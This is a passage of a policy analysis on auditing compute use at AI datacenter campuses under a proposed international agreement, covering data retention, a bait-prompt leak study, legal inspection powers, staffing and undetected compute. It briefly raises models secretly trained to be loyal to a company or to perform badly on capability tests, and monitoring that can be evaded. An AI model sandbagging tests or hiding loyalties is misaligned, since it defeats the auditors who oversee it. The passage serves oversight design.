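One compromise would be for the company to keep everything for an hour, commit to that hour's traffic, let the auditors pick a few requests for the isolated room, and delete the rest. Suppose A handled 300 million such requests in two weeks and the auditors took 300. Each request would have a one-in-a-million chance of selection, and a customer who sent 14,000 requests would have about a 1.4% chance of having at least one selected. The loss of privacy is small, but this is no longer zero retention, and the company would have to explain that in its customers' contracts.

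Plan A would also allow true zero retention only for models behind the frontier, and companies would have to log high-risk uses, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic's essay, the plan would cap true zero retention for consumers at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. That is about a tenth of the capacity on OpenAI's side of the Abilene campus.

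Customers can't easily check that companies keep the promise. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each contained passwords, web addresses or other bait that existed nowhere else, so the team knew a prompt had leaked when someone used the bait. Intruders had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Resellers had also read and passed on prompts, including some marked for zero retention.

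Constantin (2026) points out in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that a privacy setting is little help when an attacker is already inside the provider. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, dropped three of them. It also removed 125 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026).

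Confidential computing can keep the provider from reading a prompt, but the approved software inside the protected area may still save or leak it. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an audit of six such systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, a system passed its own check while running the wrong model. Kang and colleagues are now trying to prove mathematically that the software can't keep data. They have proved that one small open-source program can't create, change or delete files and can send its output through only one channel. The proof covers a model design with seven billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Such proofs would reassure customers but leave auditors with even less to inspect.

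### The case for opening the research to everyone

Plan A's total research transparency would make most of these barriers unnecessary. A research site would have three databases. The first would hold model weights, some training data and other sensitive material, and nobody, including the company's own staff, could view it directly. The second, an internal database, would hold the code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request information from it, and whatever left the site would go into the third, a public database. Companies and members of the public would bid for the limited outgoing bandwidth. They could also buy computing time on the site and run experiments on unfinished models.

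Auditors would still have to make sure the logs were complete, because the public can't examine work that a company never recorded. But many more people would read the records. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that a cheat could more easily outwit a few overworked auditors than predict every analysis the public might try.

Cotra supports the idea, partly because it would remove the limits that METR faced in its study of four companies. Governments could also write simpler rules, because competitors' researchers would have the expertise and motive to point out when a company broke the spirit of a vague one. The public could also check whether a company had trained its models to be secretly loyal to it, which would matter greatly if armies and governments relied on those models.

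Openness would also change what companies want to research. Many researchers would prefer models to keep reasoning in readable language, but each company has a reason to explore alternatives in case a rival does so first. If companies could see each other's research, each could wait, knowing it would notice if a rival started. Each would also gain less from a discovery, because rivals could copy it at once. The plan treats this weaker incentive as an advantage because it slows the race. The drawback is that companies would also have less reason to look for harmless improvements, such as cheaper ways to run a model. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post that announced the scenario, thinks the plan overstates the effect because a company can still profit from being first.

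The same commenter worries that people could use newly published methods to make existing open models dangerous. Anyone can already download those models, so guarding the weights of new ones wouldn't help. The plan acknowledges that more algorithms would leak to secret projects. Its main response would be to limit how many powerful new algorithms companies develop.

Their rough estimates of how much would leak can be set beside the guesses, given earlier, of how much safety information would reach the wider world:

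| Arrangement | Safety information that gets out | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 90% | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | 40% | 47% |
| Algorithmic security (nobody leaves) | 0% | 14% |

On these figures, total transparency looks preferable to filtered transparency, since it adds 50 percentage points of safety information and 20 points of leakage. But the authors say they aren't security experts, and the table doesn't account for how quickly secrets leak, though an algorithm that leaks after two years does less harm than one published the same day.

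National security is probably the hardest objection to overcome. Cotra acknowledges that under the plan the United States would give up much of its lead over China and its most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property. The plan predicts opposition from the leading companies and much of the US executive branch. It also warns that companies might avoid potentially embarrassing research, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they could never keep the results private.

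*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* responds to the objection that a small elite would decide which research is allowed. It agrees that American and Chinese regulators would ban extremely dangerous research, but argues that total transparency would open the evidence behind each ban to scrutiny.

Another commenter on the announcement points out that a government can't take back published research. This seems a good reason for a campus to start with separate teams and publish more as it learns what is safe to release. Cotra also expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which she thinks would make AI systems harder to trust.

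### The audit office as a target

Even with honest auditors, the audit office would attract spies. Its files could include floor plans, camera footage, network maps and the results of attacks on each company's safeguards. A list of unmonitored workloads would help a thief even more than an auditor. The auditors' tests may also require a version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and losing that version would be especially dangerous.

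The office can limit what thieves could steal from it by holding only hashes while the company holds the data, and by leaving details of unfixed weaknesses in the company's reading room. The low-trust design also calls for companies to insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch each other. The monitoring devices need similar scrutiny, so the design gives the company a copy of everything they send out.

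The auditors' own software could also leak secrets. A team with millions of log entries to read will want help from an AI model. If the team auditing company A used company B's model through B's ordinary service, A's code would pass through B's computers. The team could instead run an openly available model in the isolated room, though it might be weaker, or use A's own model, though A might have trained it to overlook A's faults.

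The government might also misuse the system. The critic's essay argues that taps on AI datacenters would make it technically easy for governments to watch almost everything people do with AI, and that they could drop the privacy rules and keep the taps. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance risk would be worse under most of the alternatives, and that Plan A could still work with far more use of zero retention. Taps that send out only hashes would answer part of the objection. But if a rule requires companies to store the traffic behind the hashes, a later government could order them to hand it over.

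The office could use Dragos's method to test its own security. Each company would plant a few unique false passwords in the files it showed its audit team, and give a sealed list of them to someone outside the office so that nobody mistook them for false records. If one of A's passwords turned up in an attempted login, investigators would know the leak came from the copy A's auditors saw. The test wouldn't catch an auditor who remembered an idea and told a friend at B.

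## Legal powers, staffing and independence of resident auditors

Private assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements in which the companies decide much of what the assessors may see. A company that invites auditors in can also ask them to leave, so government auditors on a campus would need legal rights that no company could withdraw, and enough skilled staff to use them.

### The powers the job needs

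The auditors would first need a right to enter any room at any hour without notice. A computation can leave no trace once it finishes, so a company with a day's warning could stop a secret job and wipe the machines. Auditors who work on the site can reach a hall quickly, but that doesn't help if they need an appointment to enter it.

Resident auditors would also need the power to install monitoring devices, keep them running for years and forbid the company to move them. Their right to copy records should cover every firm on the site, because at Abilene, Oracle has the chip inventory and OpenAI would have the log. They would need the power to question staff in private, and a law that protects anyone who answers honestly.

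The power to stop work needs the most care. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, stopping all 100,000 of company A's chips in the earlier example would cost $7.2 million a day, and could cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Pausing one training run costs much less, because the company can save a checkpoint and resume from it. A sensible law might let the senior auditor on the site pause a single job for 24 hours and require a higher official to approve anything longer or wider. In Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, software in the chips would eventually let either government halt them at any time, with cruder switches until then. That would be faster than a legal order, even when the halt was wrongful.

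Finally, penalties have to be large enough that companies can't expect to profit from lying. Before the auditors found Company C's rental contract, 502,000 of its chip-hours, worth about $1.5 million at the same price, were unexplained. If C had falsified its log to hide that much work, and the auditors had an even chance of finding out, any fine below $3 million would leave C better off on average. This leaves out the value of whatever C learned from the work, which might be far greater.

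Knowingly lying to a US federal agency about something material is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. This would probably cover a company giving federal auditors a false log. But prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person knew the log was false, which is hard when software writes most of the entries.

### What the laws in force allow

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to granting these powers. It puts the strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If those aren't enough, or if the Act's scientific panel issues an alert, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also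 order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Breaches, including false or misleading answers, carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers mostly let EU officials make requests from Brussels. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives them no right to station themselves in a datacenter or tap a cable. They also couldn't enter a site in Texas without American consent, though a company that sells its models in Europe would risk a large fine if it refused to hand over documents.

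California's SB 53 requires less. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. It gives state officials no right to enter a datacenter, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than the value of company C's missing chip-hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among regulators on this approach, in which companies write and publish safety frameworks. Auditors can use a framework to see what a company has promised, but someone still has to inspect the datacenter to check whether the company is keeping those promises.

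### The bills of late 2026

Three bills in Congress would go further. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ over who does the checking:

| Bill | Who would examine the models | What the government could require |
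|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with federal safety standards, limits on growth in capabilities, emergency halts |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before any advanced model is released |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

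Only the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The government could also impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

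One clause in the draft is particularly relevant to an activity log. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, set bounds on how fast a company's capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the clause could support a cap on research compute, and CAISI would then need a way to check the company's figures. But counting chips is a different job from testing models. A law for a campus should also spell out the rights to open cable ducts, query chips and leave taps in place.

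The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would start in September 2028.

The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues see as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. According to Astral Codex Ten, that practice has included a temporary ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable, which the government imposed for fear that people would use the model for hacking and terrorism, and lifted after the company promised more safeguards. The bill's sponsor, Schiff, had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Under the bill, private organisations would provide these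 monitors.

The FRONTIER Act began with bipartisan support. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. MeriTalk reported that a narrower House bill from August would expand what federal evaluators can request, but only from participating developers.

California may act first, through the ASSURE Act, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December. The bill would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit the share of compute that a company may use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. Enforcing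 either limit would require something like an activity log. Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) supports SB 27 but would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

Most of these proposals rely on private auditors, and so does the White House, whose "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But there is a decent case for using government officials instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier companies, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing. The case is stronger on a campus, because private auditors could not order a halt and would need a government's help to get through a locked door.

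### Can auditors enter without a warrant?

Even if Congress granted all these powers, a company could challenge their use as an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In 1975 the owner of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, refused to let a federal safety inspector into its working area. The inspector had no warrant and was not investigating a complaint. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with the owner, holding that Congress could not give inspectors a general right to enter workplaces without a warrant.

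The warrant the Court had in mind is fairly easy to get. Inspectors can show a judge that they picked the business under a neutral plan, such as one that sets how often to visit each type of workplace, even if they have no evidence that it has broken a rule. They can also apply without telling the business, so the visit can still be a surprise.

The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. It had already applied this exception to liquor, guns and mines before *New York v. Burger* (1987). In that case, police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to enforce the rules effectively. And the statute must substitute for a warrant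 by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting when, where and what inspectors may search.

Both sides could cite precedent on whether datacenters fall under the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. A company would cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Court declined to add hotels to the four industries it had recognized as closely regulated and warned against letting the exception become the rule. AI companies have also worked under few binding rules so far. The government would cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case in which the Court said it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could never be inspected without a warrant merely because its regulation was recent.

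A licensing law would help the government justify the searches. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, which would make it look closely regulated. But a court might object if the same statute both created the close regulation and authorized searches on that basis.

Burger's second condition could cause trouble for the government, because better monitoring devices weaken the argument for inspecting without a warrant. The government would argue that it has no time to get a warrant because computations vanish. The company could reply that nothing important would vanish while a judge read the application, since the network taps run day and night, the company hands over a hash of its log every hour and the auditors have an office across the yard.

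The delay matters less for records. *Patel* concerned hotel guest registers, and the Court held that an owner must have a chance to have a neutral official review a demand for the register before facing a penalty for refusing it. On a campus, the company will already have committed to hashes of its log. Even if a legal challenge takes a week, the company can't change an entry unnoticed, provided it must also preserve the data behind the hashes.

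Permanently installed monitoring devices raise a harder legal question than visits do. In 2023, in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. Department of Commerce*, the federal appeals court that covers Texas struck down a rule requiring charter fishing boats to carry GPS trackers. It found that the fisheries statute did not authorise the trackers and that the agency had dismissed Fourth Amendment objections without properly considering them. Congress could avoid the problem of statutory authority by explicitly authorising taps, meters and cameras in the statute. The regulator would still have to answer Fourth Amendment objections by explaining why it needs each device and what the device can't reveal. A tap that sends out only hashes would be much easier to defend than one that copies customers' conversations.

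The safest course is probably to draft the law to meet Burger's conditions and still get warrants for anything unusual. Foreign auditors could enter the same way. A 1998 statute lets international chemical weapons inspectors enter American plants with the owner's consent or, if the owner refuses, with a warrant that the US government obtains.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each operating site has at least two. They walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and follow up on problems the operator has recorded. Specialists from regional offices visit for more technical inspections. The NRC has traditionally limited a resident inspector to seven years at one plant.

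The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) access rule would suit a compute campus with little change. A nuclear plant operator must give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The operator must also provide a rent-free office. It pays fees for inspections, set at $318 an hour in fiscal year 2025, but the NRC chooses the inspectors.

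A resident inspector at a nuclear reactor reports to the NRC, which can order a shutdown, but can't shut the reactor down alone. This arrangement works partly because reactors have automatic safety systems and operators who must act on a dangerous fault themselves. An AI company may have no comparable safeguards for a training run, which is a reason to give on-site auditors the power to pause a run briefly.

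An inspector who works on site can still fail to recognise a hazard. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the damage. NRC staff had known of boric acid deposits at the plant but had not understood their significance. An auditor on a compute campus could likewise read an odd line in an AI agent's transcript and not understand what it meant.

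### The examiners inside JPMorgan

Bank regulators station far more people at a single company. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had roughly 40 more. They could ask for almost any record, but they failed to foresee one of the best-known trading losses of the decade.

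The loss arose in the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of the bank's surplus deposits. Its traders in London had built a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called one of the London traders the London Whale because the positions were so large. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

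The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described what went wrong in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank had told the OCC little about the portfolio and left it out of routine reports. But the examiners had also missed or tolerated several warnings:

| What happened at the bank | What the examiners did | The equivalent on a campus |
|---|---|---|
| The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in four months | Received notices of breaches but did not investigate | Repeated alerts from taps or meters that nobody follows up |
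| A new formula cut the office's measured risk by about half | Did not question the change when it happened | A new conversion ratio or utilization figure that shrinks research compute |
| Some regular reports stopped arriving | Did not ask for them until the press wrote about the trades | A gap in the activity log |
| Managers resisted a 2010 demand to document their investment decisions | Did not make sure that the bank complied | A promised correction that the company never makes |

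The second warning is the easiest to overlook on a campus. Lowering the assumed utilization from 40% to 20%, for example, would double the chip-hours that a company's declared work explains. Auditors should apply the new formula to the old period and ask for an explanation before they accept any change that helps the company.

In a 2014 review, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that in 2009 a team had recommended a full examination of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. The New York Fed planned examinations of the office for later years but never carried them out or discussed them with the OCC. A reorganisation in 2011 replaced much of the New York Fed's team at JPMorgan, and the people who moved took their knowledge of the risk with them. The inspector general could not say whether an examination would have uncovered the trades.

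More than a hundred examiners were in the bank, but neither agency was looking closely at the office that mattered, which seemed a low priority because it was supposed to invest cautiously. A campus audit could fail in a similar way if the auditors all watched the giant training runs and overlooked a small team that seemed unimportant. The random samples by chip-hour would help a little, but assigning each part of the company to a named auditor and requiring a visit to every part within, say, a year would help more.

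### How many people a campus would need

No government has published a staffing plan for a campus. The estimate below uses the earlier example of three companies and 200,000 chips, and assumes a separate team for each company. Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. A person who works 1,750 hours after holidays and training covers about a fifth of that, so each post needs five people.

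| Work | Skills | People |
|---|---|---|
| Watching halls, gates and deliveries, two posts day and night | Inspection, physical security | 10 |
| Checking logs and chip accounts, two per company | Accounting, data analysis | 6 |
| Re-running samples, two per company | Machine learning engineering | 6 |
| Testing models, reading transcripts, interviewing staff, four per company | AI safety research, cybersecurity | 12 |
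| Looking after taps, meters and cameras | Network and electrical engineering | 4 |
| Joint desk for deals between companies | Data analysis | 2 |
| Legal work and the security of the audit office | Law, counterintelligence | 4 |
| Management | Experience in running inspections | 2 |
| Total | | 46 |

Staffing depends more on the number of companies than on the number of chips. A fourth company would require eight more people, even if it had only a few thousand chips. If the rule covered only how companies divide their compute, the office could do without most of the 12 safety specialists.

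At the NRC's rate of $318 an hour, 46 people would cost about $25.6 million a year. A datacenter the size of xAI's Colossus 1 costs about $9.3 billion, or $1.9 billion a year if the owner spreads the cost over five years, so the auditors would add about 1.4%. The expense would be much larger relative to the budget of the agency that had to supply the staff. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, and three campus offices would use up more than 90% of that.

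An audit office could raise money through fees, as the NRC does, but specialists are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a mandatory evaluation binds companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Audits would have the same limit. If only one person in the office understood the training code, the company could avoid scrutiny of it by waiting until that person was away, even if the office had the right to question anyone.

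### Rotation, pay and growing close to the companies

Regulatory capture, the tendency of officials to start serving the industry they are supposed to oversee, seldom involves bribery. An auditor who eats lunch with the engineers every day may come to share their view of which problems are serious, and may not want to spoil a pleasant working relationship over a doubtful finding. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Its staff told him that examiners at the banks were too deferential, and that some had begun to see things the banks' way within weeks. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency began moving some of its examiners out of the big banks' offices.

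Moving the auditors off campus would make them much less useful, but they can have their own building and report to a manager elsewhere who doesn't know the company's staff. A second team could reopen a random tenth of the questions that the residents had closed. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check on private auditors, with a body that inspects them and can withdraw their accreditation.

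Rotation is the usual remedy, but it takes up staff time. An office of 46 would replace at least nine people a year under a five-year limit and about 15 under a three-year limit. If each newcomer takes six months to learn a company's systems, the office would lose 10% of its working time to learning under the five-year limit and 17% under the three-year one. The office should also stagger departures, since the New York Fed lost knowledge of the Chief Investment Office when many people left a team at once.

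AI auditors are also harder to rotate than nuclear inspectors. An inspector who moves to another company's reactor brings useful experience and few secrets, but an auditor who moved from the team auditing company A to the one auditing company B would bring knowledge of A's training methods, which the separate teams are meant to contain. The office could assign auditors to the joint desk, CAISI's laboratories or rule-writing for a year or two before they joined another company's audit team. The difficulty of rotation supports a longer limit on time with one team, probably nearer to five years than three.

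Pay affects independence because the companies that auditors oversee are also their obvious next employers. Most US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while senior researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times that. An auditor hoping for such a job has a reason not to antagonize the companies. Congress already lets the bank regulators set their own pay scales. If it did the same here, paying an extra $200,000 to each of the 22 engineers and safety specialists in the table would add $4.4 million a year to the original budget, an increase of about 17%. That wouldn't match the companies' offers, but it might keep people who like the work.

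The law also bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from accepting pay from a bank for which they recently had main responsibility. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that a former employee of company A would also have to wait before auditing it. This would make A harder to audit at first, because the people who built its systems understand them best. New recruits from A could start on the teams auditing B or C, if B and C could be sure that they had left A for good.

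The company should pay for the audit but not choose the auditor. An auditor hired by the company may fear losing the contract, which is why Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Having the company pay a fee to the government avoids this problem but makes the auditors dependent on the government instead.

That dependence is already an issue in Washington. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which the article calls CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. An auditor in that position might hear that the White House did not want a finding against a favoured company, or would welcome one against a critic of the president. The law could give the head of each audit office a fixed term,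 require written reasons for dismissal and let the office send its findings to Congress and the Commerce Secretary at the same time. It could also require that any White House instruction about a particular company go into the audit file, where the inspector general would see it.

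## What could still go unseen

Even an audit office with strong legal powers and enough staff could not account for everything. On the example campus with 200,000 chips, 672,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total available, remained unexplained after two weeks. The accounting also would not reveal any work a company had logged in the wrong category, any chips running at a site the auditors didn't know about, or research that makes progress with very few chips.

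### What a 1% gap adds up to

Laws on powerful models set their thresholds in training operations, so the auditors would need to convert the chip-hours. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization, the unexplained hours could supply

672,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 operations

in two weeks and about 2.5 × 10^25 in a year. The EU's AI Act draws its line at 10^25 operations, and the strictest duties in California's SB 53 start from 10^26. A single hidden job that took all the unexplained hours would pass the European threshold in just under five months and the Californian one in about four years. On chips two and a half times as fast, it would need about two months and 19 months. The draft treaty that would register every cluster above 16 H100s would also ban training above 10^24 operations, which the gap supplies in about two weeks.

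The gap is small compared with the compute that leading developers use. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations, and the trend points to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Nobody could use this gap to secretly train a rival to those models from scratch within a year. But further training of an existing model can take far less compute, and the hours in the gap would also be enough for about 219 experiments the size of R-1041 every two weeks.

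The unexplained hours are also split among companies. After the auditors move the rented chips into company A's account, A has 600,000 of these hours, B has 70,000 and C has 2,000. A could pass the European threshold in under six months, while B would need almost four years.

A gap of this size is easy to excuse in any single two-week account, but a hidden job can run across many of these periods because training can save a checkpoint, stop and resume weeks later. Auditors who started afresh each time would see 26 small discrepancies a year without adding them up.

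Keeping a running total makes steady hidden work easier to see, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose honest mistakes typically throw each account off by 336,000 chip-hours in either direction, and a company secretly uses the same amount every period. In any one account, the hidden work looks like an ordinary mistake. Over a year of 26 accounts, the random errors grow only to about 336,000 × √26 ≈ 1.7 million chip-hours, while the hidden work grows to 8.7 million. A running total doesn't help with an error that repeats in every account, such as a wrong utilization figure, which could look like hidden work or conceal it for as long as the auditors used that figure.

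### Work in the wrong category

Dean and Larsen estimate a 6% error under strong pressure to cheat, but that figure depends on extra safeguards, since they don't consider their basic scheme robust enough to verify a slowdown. On the example campus, a 6% error would be 12,000 chips, which could do about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. That is above California's threshold.

The estimate comes from reasoning about possible attacks and defences, not from trial audits. If a company spends 70% of its compute on R&D, an error of 6% of its total compute equals about one R&D hour in twelve. In the earlier invented example, two honest reviewers disagreed about 15% of the R&D hours, so 6% looks achievable only if the definition of capabilities research is clear or the rule counts every doubtful project as capabilities work.

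The same error does more damage under a tight cap. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions that followed the scenario by a day, includes a rough estimate of how compute affects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. With a tenth of the research compute, it would go about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the relationship holds for smaller changes too, speed is proportional to compute^0.78, because 10^0.78 is about 6. The table applies this to a company that really uses six percentage points more than it reports:

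| Reported share for capabilities | True share | Extra compute | Extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 72% | 9% | 7% |
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 23% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 30% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 85% |

The top row is Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a cap, where the error hardly matters. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and an error of six percentage points would undo part of that delay. Under a 5% cap, the same error would leave the company with more than twice its compute limit.

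A regulator can allow for the error by subtracting it from the limit. Under a 20% cap, a company whose report might be wrong by six points would have to report no more than 14%. This would give the company a reason to keep a log that is easy to check, because every point of error it removed would let it use another point of compute.

Even if every label were correct, work labeled as safety research could still advance capabilities. In one of its proposals, the AI Futures Project would leave 5% of compute for capabilities research and reserve 25% for published safety research. It assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The company would then progress as if it had 10% for capabilities research, without misreporting anything. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of perhaps 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even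 if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it only if the results are good.

### Chips that nobody has located

Auditors on a campus can notice when chips leave, but they can't look for chips hidden elsewhere. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the tracing in Plan A would miss 1.5% of existing chips.

The estimate comes from an analysis quoted in a comment under the list of research questions. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the plan competently. The analysis gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China would obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. If the remaining 20% splits evenly, there is a one-in-ten chance that China could hide more than 1.4%. An earlier start or weaker enforcement would presumably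 raise the figure. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers them.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in monitored sites, but the quoted range is a share of the world's compute. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

Experience with export controls is another reason for caution. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and news investigations account for fewer than 300,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of China's total, both about 2.8 million, but claims accuracy only to within an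 order of magnitude. Treaty inspectors should do much better than outside researchers because they could open customer records and enter buildings, but many chips would already be missing when they started.

The danger from hidden chips depends on how quickly a secret project could use them. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that 1.5% of the world's compute would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The sixfold estimate allows a rough check. Suppose a leading company has a fifth of the world's compute and needs 1.5 years at full speed to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project uses that duration as an example. A secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would have about one-thirteenth as much as the company, so its progress would be about 7.5 times slower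 and take about 11 years. Across the published range of uncertainty, it would take between 6 and 16 years. A decade is a reasonable central guess, but a government shouldn't treat it as a guarantee, especially since stolen models or leaked algorithms would shorten it.

A company may also use chips elsewhere without hiding them. For example, it might buy training data that a supplier generated with AI, and the supplier's chip-hours would not appear in the company's log. Dean and Larsen list uncounted external compute among the errors that worry them most, partly because it can happen without explicit deception. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data at all.

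Renting compute at least leaves a payment record. At the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour, 2,000 chips for a year would cost about $52 million, and an accountant could probably find that payment more easily than an inspector could find the chips. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist say they think cloud providers could probably detect customers who split or change workloads to avoid regulation. The auditors would need those providers' help, and a provider in an unfriendly country might refuse.

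### Research that needs few chips

A limit on chip-hours slows research only to the extent that research depends on chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting compute by 90% would reduce the speed of research by about 83%. It doesn't know how much a ban on large experiments alone would slow the discovery of better algorithms. If the effect is small, the group would consider limiting total compute instead.

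Some progress barely shows up in the log. The AI Futures Project expects that people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models even during a pause in which companies used all their chips to serve customers. If one of these methods halved the computing needed for each answer, the same research allowance could later run twice as many AI researchers.

Auditors could test each company's strongest internal model every few months and compare its improvement with the research in the log. An unexpected jump might come from hidden compute, mislabelled work or a clever idea, and auditors could start their questions there. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to tighten or loosen compute limits in response to such measurements. A company might train its model to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model on the tested tasks and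 reviewing the company's research.

The measurements are still imprecise. A modest secret advance could easily fit within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up at Anthropic.

Secret projects could benefit even more from efficient methods. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's list pointed out that, if a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run over a million brain-sized systems. The reply was that algorithms spread to secret projects while compute doesn't, so Plan A would add compute and strictly limit new algorithms. The commenter then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. Keeping them unpublished would slow such a project but can't rule out rediscovery.

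Astral Codex Ten expects this problem to limit how long any such agreement can last. Once someone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, a few scattered machines will be enough to violate the agreement, and inspectors could not find them all.

### The errors side by side

Operations per year give a common scale for three of the errors:

| What might go unseen | Size | Operations in a year |
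|---|---|---|
| Unexplained compute on the campus | 1%, or 2,000 chips | 2.5 × 10^25 |
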